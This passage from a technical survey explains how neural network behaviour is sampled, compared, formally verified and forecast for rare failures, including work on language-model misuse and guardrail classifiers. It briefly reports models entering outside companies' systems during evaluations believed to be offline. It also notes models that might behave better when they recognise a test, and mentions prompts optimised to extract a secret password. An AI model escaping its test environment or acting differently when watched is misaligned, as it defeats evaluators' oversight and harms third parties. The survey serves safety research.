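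A revised version of the preprint covers larger models. The output is now the negative log-likelihood (NLL), the average over the tokens of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave the token. An NLL of 3 corresponds to a typical token probability of e^−3, about 5%. For GPT-2 with 25 tokens, the researchers looked at 30 bins of width 0.1, each with 30 to 300 distinct texts. They looked at 10 bins for GPT-2 with 100 tokens and 10 for Llama 2 with 25 tokens. For both models, the most likely texts mainly repeated phrases, and the least likely were hard to understand. Around an NLL of 3.5, GPT-2 produced a company address and an email address, so this kind of sampling may recover private information from the training data.

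The revised version also uses a proposal that can change several pixels or words at once, because changing one at a time is slow. Liu and colleagues later combined such proposals with two older techniques from physics, parallel tempering and histogram reweighting. In parallel tempering, several random walks run at different "temperatures", which determine how strongly each walk favours likely texts, and the walks sometimes swap places. Swapping helps a walk that is stuck among similar texts move to different ones.

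Histogram reweighting then removes the known bias. In the three-pixel example, suppose that a walk favours white pixels and gives every image a weight of 2^z. It visits the four outputs in the ratio

$$1 \times 1 : 3 \times 2 : 3 \times 4 : 1 \times 8 = 1 : 6 : 12 : 8.$$

Dividing by the weights 1, 2, 4 and 8 recovers the counts, 1:3:3:1. The weights are fixed beforehand, so this method doesn't need a running estimate of the counts. It still fails if the walks never reach some of the texts.

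*OmniInput* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025), the journal version of this work, also tests OLMo, a family of open language models, and reports that the method gave correct results in an input space small enough to enumerate. It refers to "internet-scale data" instead of all possible inputs. Such data contains much more than a benchmark but much less than every sequence of tokens.

### Comparing two language models

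Model-diff, the group's 2024 method for comparing two language models, uses one set of texts that are fairly likely under model A and another set that are fairly likely under model B. For GPT-2 on 25-token texts, "fairly likely" means an NLL between 2 and 4. The lower limit excludes texts that merely repeat themselves, and the upper limit excludes random strings.

The upper limit excludes almost all texts. A text of 25 tokens with an NLL of at most 4 has a probability of at least e^−100 under the model. The probabilities of all texts add up to 1, so at most e^100, or about 3 × 10^43, of the 3.4 × 10^117 possible texts can meet the limit. Model-diff therefore examines at most one sequence in 10^74. Each increase of 0.1 in the upper limit raises the bound on the number of texts by a factor of e^2.5, about 12. If the real number grows at a similar rate, most of the texts lie close to the upper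 limit, and the comparison depends heavily on the limit the analyst chooses.

The computer samples texts from A's set, with every text equally likely, and runs B on them. It then samples from B's set in the same way and runs A on those texts. Liu and colleagues use the texts that belong to both sets to compare the sets' sizes without counting either one. Suppose that 80 of 100 texts sampled from A's set also belong to B's, and 200 of 300 sampled from B's set also belong to A's. A's set is then 100/80 = 1.25 times as large as the shared part, and B's is 300/200 = 1.5 times as large. B's set is therefore 1.5/1.25 = 1.2 times the size of A's.

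To check the method, the researchers trained two small models on eight-digit sequences whose digits sum to a multiple of 30. There are only 10^8 eight-digit sequences, so they could also run both models on all of them. The table gives the number of texts of each kind relative to the first.

| Models A and B | A's texts: less likely under B | A's texts: more likely under B | B's texts: more likely under A | B's texts: less likely under A |
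|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toy models, sampled | 1 | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.75 |
| Toy models, all 10^8 sequences | 1 | 0.72 | 0.56 | 0.73 |
| GPT-2 small and medium, 25 tokens | 1 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 1.03 |
| GPT-2 small and medium, 100 tokens | 1 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 29.84 |
| Llama and Llama 2 (7B), 25 tokens | 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1.61 |

In the toy case, the sampled numbers were within about 4% of the true ones. Ordinary sampling, without the reweighting, gave the wrong distribution because it favoured the most likely sequences.

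The larger models rarely gave high probability to the same texts, and nearly all the texts in one model's set were less likely under the other. This is probably due in part to how the method chooses texts. If a model gives some poor texts too high a probability, those texts end up in its set, and another model will usually not overrate the same ones.

But this doesn't always happen. Liu and colleagues also compared GPT-2 small with a copy whose weights they had changed slightly at random. The original gave a lower NLL to almost all the texts, including those from the copy's own set. They suggest that this pattern could help to detect altered copies of a model that are passed off as new. The test used one small model and a very simple alteration, so it isn't clear whether the pattern would hold after further training.

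People also scored some of the texts on which the two GPT-2 models disagreed by 0.6 to 1 in NLL. Precision was nearly the same, at 0.56 for the small model's texts and 0.58 for the medium model's. The medium model had higher relative recall, 0.57 against 0.32, because of the counts. The researchers also read texts from the extremes and found topics on which the models differed. For example, the medium model gave much lower probabilities to some database entries from the small model's set.

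The result for 100 tokens needs more caution. Liu and colleagues report a ratio of 29.84 with a standard deviation of 3.14 over three runs. Those runs apparently repeated only the second stage, in which the computer compares texts it has already sampled, so the deviation would not include errors from the sampling. The three printed examples for GPT-2 small at this length are almost the same text, a long string of phrases about drawing, moving and love. If the walk spent much of its time near such a text, the true ratio could be very different from 30.

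### How far the method reaches

The largest image spaces the group has sampled are those of small grey digits and CIFAR-10's 32 by 32 colour pictures. Its longest texts have 100 tokens, whereas real prompts often have thousands, and its largest language models have about 7 billion weights. The group left ImageNet-sized photographs to future samplers. More computers would not automatically solve the problem of scale, because in the Wang-Landau method, two walks that update the same bins at the same time produce wrong counts.

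Complete enumeration has confirmed the sampled counts only in very small spaces, with 2^25 images or 10^8 sequences. All the counts of network inputs described here come from overlapping teams around Weitang Liu at the University of California, San Diego, and no other group seems to have repeated them. Studies of weight settings and magnet-like models use Wang and Landau's method to count other things, so they don't test these results.

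The methods also need a single number for each input. A yes-or-no classifier produces one, and so does a language model when the number of interest is the probability it assigns to a text. But people mostly use language models for their replies. To count the prompts that lead to a dangerous reply, an analyst would need a reliable numerical score for danger and would then have to sample with it. Physicists have extended Wang and Landau's method to several outputs at once, and Liu and colleagues name this as a next step. Estimating the probability of one rare output is a separate task, and an easier one than mapping the whole distribution.

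A sampler can also miss part of the output range without any sign of it. After ten days, the original Wang-Landau run had found only logits between −55 and −53, and someone who knew nothing else about the network might have concluded that it had no other outputs. For ResNet-18, Liu and colleagues knew that some inputs had logits above the cliff at −33 because they had test images that produced them. There would be no such clue for a dangerous output that no test has ever produced. An empty bin may mean that no input produces a logit in that range, or only that the walk has not found one, and longer sampling cannot prove which.

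## Can a property be proved for every input?

A proof can sometimes show that a bin of the histogram is empty, which sampling cannot do. In formal verification, an analyst chooses a region D of the input space and a condition on the outputs, such as the logit staying below 50. A program called a verifier then searches for either a proof that the condition holds for every input in D or a counterexample, which is an input in D that violates it. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) lists a third possible answer, "inconclusive", for when the verifier finds neither.

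A proof can cover far more inputs than anyone could test, because the verifier uses the network's weights to analyse whole sets of inputs at once.

### A network with two inputs

Take a network with two inputs, both between 0 and 1, and two ReLU units:

$$f(x_1, x_2) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2).$$

Suppose we want to prove that *f* is never negative. The simplest method is interval arithmetic, which tracks only a lower and an upper bound on each quantity. The sum x₁ + x₂ lies between 0 and 2, and ReLU leaves that range unchanged. The difference x₁ − x₂ lies between −1 and 1, and ReLU narrows that to between 0 and 1. So *f* is at least 0 − 1 = −1 and at most 2 − 0 = 2.

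This range is correct but too wide, because interval arithmetic treats the two units as if they could vary independently. The range proves that *f* never exceeds 3, but not that *f* is never negative. To reach −1, an input would need x₁ + x₂ = 0 and x₁ − x₂ = 1 at the same time, which is impossible for inputs between 0 and 1.

Linear bounds keep some of the connection between them. When *u* is between −1 and 1, ReLU(*u*) is never above the straight line (*u* + 1)/2. Substituting this line for the second unit gives

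$$f \;\ge\; x_1 + x_2 - \frac{x_1 - x_2 + 1}{2} \;=\; \frac{x_1 + 3x_2 - 1}{2} \;\ge\; -\frac12 .$$

This result is closer, but still not enough to prove the property. Both calculations use bound propagation, which carries bounds through the network layer by layer. The bounds include every output the network can produce, and may include some it can't. *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks* (2026) explains that if everything within the bounds satisfies the condition, the network does too.

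To finish the proof, we split the inputs by the sign of x₁ − x₂. If x₁ ≥ x₂, the second unit is on, and *f* = (x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ − x₂) = 2x₂. If x₁ < x₂, the unit is off, and *f* = x₁ + x₂. Neither expression can be negative. In each case the network reduces to a single weighted sum, as in the flat-sided regions that Hein and colleagues used.

Branch and bound automates this procedure. The verifier first computes bounds for the whole region. If they are too loose to decide whether the property holds, it splits the region in two and computes bounds for each part. It keeps splitting the undecided parts until it has proved the property for every part or found a counterexample.

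Whether the proof succeeds depends on how we split the inputs. We could have cut them into small squares of side *h* and used interval arithmetic on each. Along the bottom edge, where x₂ = 0 and *f* is exactly 0, this would give a lower bound of −*h*. With squares of side 0.01, we could prove that *f* never falls below −0.01, but we could not prove that *f* is never negative, however small we made the squares.

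A complete verifier keeps splitting the problem into smaller cases until it has decided all of them, which can take exponential time. An incomplete verifier stops earlier and leaves some cases undecided. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) notes that verifiers for large networks are usually incomplete.

### Collision warnings for aircraft

ACAS Xu helps unmanned aircraft avoid collisions. One version looked up its advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which raised concerns about memory on certified aircraft hardware. Engineers therefore trained 45 small networks that could replace the table and needed less than 3 megabytes. Each network takes five numbers (the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds) and scores five possible pieces of advice, from "clear of conflict" to a strong turn.

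Earlier certification work had tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but a network could still give bad advice in a situation between those tested. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) wrote ten properties, each covering a whole region of flight situations, and built a verifier to check them. For example, they proved in about eight hours that 42 networks never advise "clear of conflict" in a certain range of situations with the other aircraft directly ahead. Proving a property about distant, slower aircraft took more than four days for 41 networks, and the verifier ran out of time on the other four. For one network, Reluplex found an input on which the advice disagreed with the original table, confirming a problem already suspected from simulations.

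Each network has 300 ReLU units, so it has up to 2^300 (about 10^90) patterns of on and off units. The four-day proof needed only about 1.5 million splits, because a single bound can rule out a huge number of patterns at once.

There is no guarantee that this will always work. Katz and colleagues also proved that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. One can see why it is hard by turning a logic puzzle into a network. The puzzle is to choose "true" or "false" for a set of variables so that every clause in a list is true. Write 1 for true and 0 for false. For the clause "*a* or *b* or not *c*", use the unit

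$$\mathrm{ReLU}(c - a - b),$$

which is 1 if the clause is false and 0 if it is true. For each variable *x*, add the term *x* − ReLU(2*x* − 1), which is zero at 0 and 1 but positive in between. The sum of all these terms is zero exactly when the inputs solve the puzzle. A verifier that can tell whether this network's output is always positive can therefore tell whether the puzzle has a solution.

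No known method solves every puzzle of this kind in time that grows polynomially with the puzzle's size, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. This concerns the worst case, but many practical problems are much easier.

### What verifiers could do in 2026

Researchers have compared verifiers in a yearly competition since 2020. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for thirteen tools on 3,373 problems in the main track. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bounds with branch and bound and runs on a graphics processor. It proved the property or found a valid counterexample in 3,164 problems (93.8%).

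The winner solved all 186 ACAS Xu problems within the 116-second limit for each, including the five on which Reluplex had run out of time. It also solved problems on 100 networks built from logic puzzles with up to 100 variables. The table shows its results on some other benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Weights in the network | Region of inputs | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety of controlled machines (Cersyve) | 1,000 to 4,000 | Every state within set limits, 2 to 6 numbers | 12 of 12 |
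| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | Changes to one or more pixels of a photograph | 18 of 18 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | Small changes to a test image | 160 of 200 |
| Networks trained to be verifiable | Not stated | Small changes to a test image | 38 of 60 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | Changes of up to 1/255 per colour value | 123 of 200 |

The number of weights is a poor guide to how hard a property is to prove. If the region is small enough, most ReLU units stay either on or off throughout it, so even a very large network may need few splits. The transformers are far smaller than VGG-16, but they contain operations that are harder to bound.

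The 93.8% also depends on which problems people submitted. The proposers of the transformer problems made many of them hard on purpose by removing images that a simple method could verify and images for which a standard attack found a counterexample.

Some developers train networks to make such proofs easier. One of the competition's CIFAR-10 networks classifies 85.4% of test images correctly, and α,β-CROWN could prove for 60.3% of the images that the answer stays right under any change of up to 2/255 per colour value. It left another 14.3% undecided after 1,000 seconds each. A network of the same design, trained to withstand changes of 8/255, classified only 57.7% correctly, with proofs for 34.6%.

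### Can one trust the verifier?

Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it. A claimed proof is harder to check, and the competition accepts one unless another tool finds a valid counterexample. The tool ACT claimed proofs for all 200 transformer problems, 77 more than the winner. No other tool found a valid counterexample to any of them, but ACT received penalties for ten answers on other benchmarks, so its claim needs independent confirmation. Vibecheck, which two researchers created in about two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, came second overall. It received no penalties in the main track, though that does not prove its code correct. Ladner and colleagues say that a long-term goal is to have proofs that a separate program can check.

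Most proofs also treat the network as a function on exact real numbers, while computers round their results. In 64-bit floating-point arithmetic, 10^16 + 1 − 10^16 gives 0 if the computer works from left to right, but 1 if it subtracts first. Two devices that add the same numbers in different orders can therefore produce different outputs. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) warns that a proof about the ideal network may not hold for the deployed one. The risk is greatest when an output lies very close to the limit set by the property. A verifier can reduce this risk by including rounding errors in its bounds.

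### Small neighbourhoods and whole input spaces

Most of the image problems in the competition concern local robustness. The verifier takes a test image and tries to prove that the network gives the same answer for every image within a set distance of it. Such a proof rules out all adversarial examples within that distance, including any that attacks would miss.

But these neighbourhoods are tiny. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, and a change of up to 2/255 allows at most five possibilities for each, so a neighbourhood contains at most 5^3072, or about 10^2147, images. Proofs for 10,000 test images would cover at most one in 10^5247 of the input space. More importantly, the images at the centres come from P, so the 60.3% above is an average over P, with the same limits as ordinary test accuracy.

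One remedy is to certify each input when it arrives. Suppose a network's design guarantees that the gap between any two of its logits changes by at most K for each unit of distance between inputs. If the top logit exceeds the next highest by *m*, no input closer than *m*/K can have a different answer. For example, if *m* = 3 and K = 2, the answer is the same for every input less than 1.5 away. This holds whether or not the input resembles the training data. It does not guarantee that the answer is right, and an image of static can be certified just as a photograph can.

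The certifying program must also be correct. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (Tobler, Syeda and Murray, 2025) reports that earlier certifiers could issue false certificates that an attacker could exploit, partly because they often estimated K with methods that do not guarantee an upper limit. Tobler and colleagues therefore wrote a certifier and formally verified its code.

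Global robustness is a claim about every pair of nearby inputs in the input space. It cannot require that nearby inputs always get the same class, because only a classifier that gives every input the same answer would meet that requirement. If an image classified as a zero is turned into an image classified as a one by changing one pixel by one grey level at a time, the class must change at some step, and the images before and after that step are almost identical.

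Katz and colleagues instead required that the output scores change by at most ε whenever the inputs differ by at most δ. The two-input network above has this property with ε = 2δ, since both 2x₂ and x₁ + x₂ change by at most 2δ. To check it for a real network, a verifier has to analyse two copies of the network together, which doubles the number of ReLU units, and it can't restrict the inputs to a small region. In 2017, Katz and colleagues could prove the property only for small networks.

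A newer version allows the predicted class to change near a decision boundary but requires it to be stable wherever the network is highly confident. According to *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026), earlier verifiers for this property could handle at most tens of neurons, while local ones handled thousands. The paper presents a faster method that bounds the difference between the two copies of the network. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (2026) adapts branch and bound to such paired problems.

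The methods used for proofs about single inputs can also cover a whole input space if it has few dimensions. In the Cersyve benchmark, a network marks some states of a controlled machine as safe. The verifier has to prove that every marked state meets the safety limits and that the machine never moves from a marked state to an unmarked one. The proof must cover every state within the machine's bounds, not just selected test points. The winning verifier settled all twelve problems, proving six and finding counterexamples for the other six.

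### Transformers and text

A transformer's attention step multiplies quantities that both depend on the input, then applies softmax. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026) identifies these two operations as the main reason transformers are harder to verify. For example, the product *x*(1 − *x*) is never more than 0.25 when *x* is between 0 and 1, but interval arithmetic gives an upper bound of 1. Splitting the range at 0.5 lowers the bound to 0.5. More splits bring the bound closer to 0.25 but never reach it, whereas one split made the ReLU network exactly linear in each part.

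*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) develops certificates for attention in pretrained language models, including BERT-tiny and GPT-2. These certificates also concern bounded neighbourhoods of particular inputs. The two networks in the competition's vision transformer benchmark had at most 76,000 weights. A language model with 7 billion weights is about 90,000 times as large.

With text, it is also unclear what a small neighbourhood of a sentence would be, since adding "not" can reverse the meaning and a complete rewording can preserve it. To deal with this, the competition's safeNLP benchmark uses a language model to turn each sentence into a list of 30 numbers. For a given sentence, such as a question about whether the user is talking to a robot, the neighbourhood is the smallest box that contains the lists for a set of generated rewordings. The verifier must then prove that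 a small classifier gives the right answer everywhere in the box.

α,β-CROWN settled all 1,080 of these problems, and in 662 of them it found a counterexample. But a counterexample is only a point in the box, and there may be no sentence that corresponds to it. A successful proof has the opposite weakness, since a new rewording may fall outside the box. The proof also leaves out the language model that produces the numbers.

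*Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) takes a related approach to guardrail classifiers, which screen a chatbot's prompts for harmful requests. It models the region of the classifier's internal values where harmful prompts fall, and certifies the classifier's behaviour in that region. The less accurate this model is for the prompts people actually send, the less relevant the certificate is.

A verifier that can only run the network may have to try every text up to the length limit, because any text it skips could be the only one that violates the property. For GPT-2 with a limit of 25 tokens, that means 3.4 × 10^117 runs. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) concludes that practical verification needs a structured set of inputs, such as all texts that follow a formal grammar. Such a set suits a system that accepts commands in a fixed format, but it excludes most of what people type into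 a chatbot.

### Writing down what to prove

Even a perfect verifier needs a condition to check, and nobody can write a formula for "this picture shows a dog". Local robustness avoids the problem by taking the right answer from the label of a test image, so it depends on test images.

A second network can sometimes supply part of the definition. In one of the competition's benchmarks, a generator network produces slanted versions of a handwritten digit, and the verifier has to prove that a classifier recognises every version within a certain range. α,β-CROWN solved all 72 of these problems. Slanting a digit is a more realistic change than altering each pixel separately, but the proofs cover only the slanted digits that the generator can produce.

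Narrower safety properties are often easier to write. The rule about an aircraft directly ahead needs only a few inequalities, and a limit on a drug dose would too. Another competition benchmark includes the requirement that a network's output rise when its input does.

Such formulas can still fail to express what the engineers want. One of the ten ACAS Xu properties was that "clear of conflict" should never be the worst-rated advice when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. Reluplex correctly found violations in 35 networks, but Katz and colleagues report that this behaviour later turned out to be acceptable, because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice.

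Ordinary software has the same problem. *How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (2026) points out that verification tools can show that a program meets its specification but help little in judging whether the specification captures what people meant. For a chatbot, "never help with a crime" is much harder to formalise than "never output this exact password". *Grading the Graders* (2026) makes a similar distinction for programs that check a language model's reasoning. Checking can be complete for formal properties, but not for open-ended questions such as a medical diagnosis.

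### Guaranteed safe AI

The most ambitious proposal is to prove properties of a system's effects on the world. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple and co-authors, describes a family of approaches with three components. A world model describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier provides a quantitative guarantee that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

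Suppose a patient's blood sugar is 10 mmol/L and must not fall below 4. If each unit of insulin lowers it by 1 to 3 mmol/L in the world model, a verifier can prove that any dose up to 2 units is safe, since 10 − 2 × 3 = 4. But if one unit actually lowers this patient's blood sugar by 4 mmol/L, a 2-unit dose brings it down to a dangerous 2 mmol/L, even though the proof is still valid for the world model.

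The main objection to the proposal is that the world model is hard to get right. Mukundan and colleagues argue that a distribution over inputs needs evidence connecting it to actual use, and a world model needs such evidence too. In the breaches that Anthropic disclosed in July 2026, the evaluators believed that the test machines were offline. A safety proof based on that belief would not have protected the companies whose systems the models entered.

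Dalrymple and co-authors reply in part that a world model need only cover the effects relevant to the specification, and that it can allow for more possibilities than will really occur. In the insulin example, a cautious modeller could let the effect of each unit range from 1 to 5. The proof would then also hold for the patient above, but the largest provably safe dose would fall to 1.2 units. If the modeller allows for an effect of any size, no dose is provably safe. As with interval arithmetic, a model that includes too many possibilities is correct, but nothing useful can be proved with it.

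How well this trade-off works depends on the application. The Cersyve problems already combine a network with a model of a machine's movements, and engineers can test that model against the machine. For a chatbot, the effects that matter include what people do after reading its answers, and nobody has a model that puts reliable limits on that.

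## Can rare failures be estimated before they are seen?

Suppose a developer draws *n* inputs independently from Q and the network fails on none of them. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − *p*)^*n*, or roughly $e^{-np}$. This falls to 5% when

$$p \approx \frac{\ln 20}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n},$$

so at 95% confidence the failure rate is at most about 3/*n*. Three million clean tests still allow a rate of one in a million, which means 1,000 failures for every billion queries. To bring the limit down to one in a billion, the developer needs about three billion clean tests.

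Aviation engineers faced the problem of estimating rare failures decades ago. Equipment whose failure could bring down an airliner is commonly required to fail in that way at most once in a billion hours of operation, or about 114,000 years. In 1993, Ricky Butler and George Finelli concluded that testing could not establish such a low failure rate for software. The same year, Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini explained how little assurance a period without failures gives. If we start by treating all failure rates as equally likely, a system that has run for *t* hours without failing has a probability of *t*/(*t* + *s*) of running for another *s* hours without failing. Its chance of lasting another *t* hours is therefore 50%. After a million hours without failure, its chance of lasting another billion is about 0.1%.

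Butler and Finelli argued that the failure rates of redundant programs can be multiplied only if the programs fail independently. If two separately written programs each fail in one hour out of 100,000, and the system fails only when both do, multiplication gives one system failure in 10 billion hours. But programmers may make the same mistakes, and a test that could rule this out at such low rates would take as long as testing the system directly.

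Language models are easier to test than aircraft, because a developer can run thousands of copies at once. A popular service handles three billion prompts in a few days. But a person or an automatic judge has to check the answers. If an automatic judge wrongly flags one in a million harmless answers, it will raise about 3,000 false alarms over three billion of them. Retraining also creates a new network, so strictly speaking the count of tested prompts restarts at zero.

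### Searching for failures and correcting for the search

Wu and Hilton use the term "low probability estimation" for estimating how often a network's output has some yes-or-no property when this is too rare to measure by random sampling. The inputs are drawn from a precisely defined distribution.

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* tested estimation methods on transformers with one, two and four layers, using eight kinds of text as input. Each model always output the token with the highest logit, and the methods estimated how often this would be a particular token, *t*. The target tokens had probabilities between 10^−9 and 10^−5, which were measured by running the models on 2^32 random inputs, about 4.3 billion. The estimation methods could make only 2^16 model calls, or 65,536. A random sample of that size would include a token with probability 10^−5 about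 half the time, and one with probability 10^−9 about once in 15,000 attempts.

One group of methods uses importance sampling. The computer draws inputs from a different distribution V, which favours inputs likely to produce *t*, and gives each success a weight that cancels the favouritism:

$$\Pr_{x \sim W}[f(x) = t] = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim V}\left[\frac{W(x)}{V(x)}\,\mathbf{1}[f(x) = t]\right].$$

The symbol **1** stands for 1 if the condition in brackets is true and 0 otherwise.

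Suppose there are a billion equally likely inputs, and ten of them produce *t*. The true probability of *t* is then 10^−8. A search has narrowed the candidates to 1,000 inputs, which include all ten, and V spreads half its probability evenly over these and half over the rest. Each candidate has a probability of 0.0005 under V, so about one draw in 200 produces *t*. Each of those draws has a weight of 10^−9/0.0005, or 2 × 10^−6, and multiplying this by 1/200 gives the true probability of 10^−8. In 65,536 draws, sampling from V would produce *t* about 330 times, while sampling all inputs equally would probably never produce it.

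If the search had found only four of the ten inputs, the estimate would almost certainly be about 4 × 10^−9. The formula is still correct on average, because V gives the other six some probability, but the computer would hardly ever draw them. If the search had found none, the estimate would almost always be zero. In either case, the analyst could not tell from the result alone that the search had missed any inputs.

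Wu and Hilton tried two ways of choosing V. One uses gradients to decide which tokens to favour at each position, and the other takes a random walk through possible texts.

### Recombining halves of different runs

Quadratic logit decomposition, or QLD, runs the model on random inputs instead of searching for particular ones, and records the internal values from which the last step computes the logits. It splits each record into a part *a*, which lies along a direction that favours the target token, and the remainder *b*. Then it combines every *a* with every *b*. With *n* runs this gives *n*² synthetic records, so 2^16 model calls give 2^32 records.

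For example, suppose the model outputs the target token only when *a* and *b* each have a value that occurs once in 10,000 runs. If the two are independent, the token's probability is 10^−8. The two values will almost certainly not occur together in any of the 65,536 runs, but each will occur in about 6.5 of them. About 43 of the 4.3 billion combinations of *a* and *b* will therefore contain both values, which again gives a probability of 10^−8.

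The weakness is the one that Butler and Finelli found in redundant software. If the network never produces those two values together, the true probability is zero, but QLD still reports 10^−8. The method first rescales the internal values to remove correlations between them, which is not enough to make them independent. (A number that is equally likely to be −1, 0 or 1 has no correlation with its own square, although it determines the square completely.)

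Wu and Hilton found that importance sampling was more accurate than methods such as QLD, and that both were more accurate than random sampling. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, repeated the comparison on the same models and found that the ranking depends on how one scores the errors. For a true probability *q* and an estimate *r*, Wu and Hilton used the loss

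$$\frac{q}{r} - \ln\frac{q}{r} - 1.$$

An estimate ten times too high has a loss of 1.4, one ten times too low has a loss of 6.7, and an estimate of zero has an infinite loss. Importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest tokens because it found no input that triggered them. To avoid infinite losses, Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities. In a real application, those probabilities would be unknown, because the method is supposed to estimate them.

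Parulekar and Liu used a loss that stays finite for estimates of zero, and left the estimates unadjusted. They also added a method based on splitting, which breaks one rare event into a chain of fairly common ones. The method starts with a population of internal values and keeps those that come closest to making the model output the target token. It copies these, moves each copy at random without letting it drop below the level already reached, and repeats the selection. The estimate is the product of the shares kept at each stage. If half are kept each time, the estimate after thirty stages is 2^−30, or about one in a billion.

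Splitting was the most accurate method on the one-layer and four-layer models, and tied with QLD on the two-layer model, when the loss weighted overestimates and underestimates about equally. QLD did better than splitting when the loss penalized underestimates much more heavily, because it tends to overestimate. An auditor worried about catastrophes may accept that bias to miss fewer dangers. Splitting's estimates for individual tokens also varied more widely. The method moves through internal values that actual text may never produce, so it needs a fitted distribution to determine which are plausible, and Parulekar and Liu traced some severe underestimates to a poor fit.

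These results all concern single tokens and models with at most four layers. Newer methods deal with whole replies, which a deployed model usually draws at random. Angell and colleagues estimate the probability that one fixed prompt leads to a harmful reply. Their V is a deliberately unsafe version of the model, which produces harmful replies more often, and they reweight its replies as shown above. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, need no second model. (This is a different group from the one that counts outputs with physicists' methods.) They run many partial replies side by side and regularly move computing time to those that seem more likely to end in the rare event. They report gains on both small models and large modern ones. Dorman and Gillman (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, describe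 the field as "still in its infancy".

### Forecasting from near misses

A prompt that has never produced a harmful reply may still have some chance of producing one. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measure this chance with the elicitation probability, which is the probability that a randomly sampled reply to a given query shows a certain behaviour. Even when a test of 1,000 queries produces no harmful replies, their elicitation probabilities can show that some of the queries are much more dangerous than others.

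The forecast extends the pattern of the most dangerous queries to a larger number. Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability *p* into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln *p*), which rises with *p* and spreads out the tiny values. They then fit a straight line to the ten highest scores:

$$\ln(\text{share of queries with a score above } \psi) \approx a\psi + b.$$

Extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest of many random values, gives a reason to expect such a line. Under fairly general conditions, the upper tail of a distribution approaches one of three standard shapes, one of which, the Gumbel distribution, fits a line. To forecast the highest score among *n* queries, one sets the share to 1/*n* and solves for ψ.

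On this line, making the deployment ten times larger always multiplies −ln *p* by the same factor. Say that one query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10^−6, and one in 1,000 has at least 10^−4. The exponent has shrunk from 6 to 4, a factor of 2/3, and the forecast continues in the same way:

| Number of queries | Exponent | Elicitation probability of the worst query |
|---|---|---|
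| 100 | 6 | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 | 4 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 2.67 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 | 1.78 | 1.7% |

A developer who tests 1,000 such queries once each will probably see no failures. The forecast for 100,000 queries is that one of them will produce a failure about once in sixty attempts.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base models, all from 2024. Another language model wrote 100,000 queries asking for instructions to make each of ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological substances. In most tests, the behaviour was producing a specific harmful sentence or keyword, whose probability the researchers could compute without sampling thousands of replies.

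Of the misuse forecasts that used 900 queries to predict the worst of 90,000, 86% were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across a wider range of test and deployment sizes, the reported share was 72%, and the reported average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. If those two figures cover the same forecasts, the 28% that missed by more than a factor of ten were wrong by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the highest ones, was too low 72% of the time.

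Jones and colleagues state that these forecasts assume test and deployment queries come from the same distribution. They also consider only attackers who do not adapt to the model's replies. The method therefore predicts what happens as the number of queries grows, but only if Q equals P. The forecasts would also fail if the model could recognise a test and behaved better during it. Data from a small public trial can narrow the gap between P and Q, but Jones and colleagues note that this does not help with changes over time.

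### When a rare kind of query is missing

Even with a single distribution, a small test set may contain none of the most dangerous kind of query. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) shows that this lowers the forecast, because the line then describes only the ordinary queries. The paper also tests the method on real chatbot prompts from a dataset that marked them as toxic, where the behaviour was starting a reply with an offensive word. The forecast for the worst prompt was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one example with a 0.6-billion-parameter model, it was too low by 1.8 orders of magnitude.

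They address this by changing the model instead of the forecasting method. During fine-tuning, they repeatedly split a set of inputs at random into a small test set and a large deployment set. They forecast the deployment set's highest scores from the test set and train the model to reduce the forecast's error.

Training can reduce this error by making the model more dangerous, for instance by raising the risk scores of its riskiest deployment inputs to match a high forecast. This happened in an early run, where the squared error fell by a factor of about nine but the highest probability of failure on new inputs rose from about 0.11 to over 0.5. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore block any part of the training signal that would raise an input's risk score.

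The main language experiment is a game in which the model must keep a password secret. About 0.3% of the prompts contain text optimised to extract it. A test set of 44 prompts contains 0.14 of these on average, while a deployment set of 891 contains almost three. Forecast training divided the squared forecast error on new passwords by about 60. Ordinary safety training, which lowers the risk scores, divided it by less than six, though it reduced the worst leak probability about as much as forecast training did. In a simulated grid with rare traps, forecast training reduced the error about as much as ordinary reward training did, by factors of 14 and 15 respectively.

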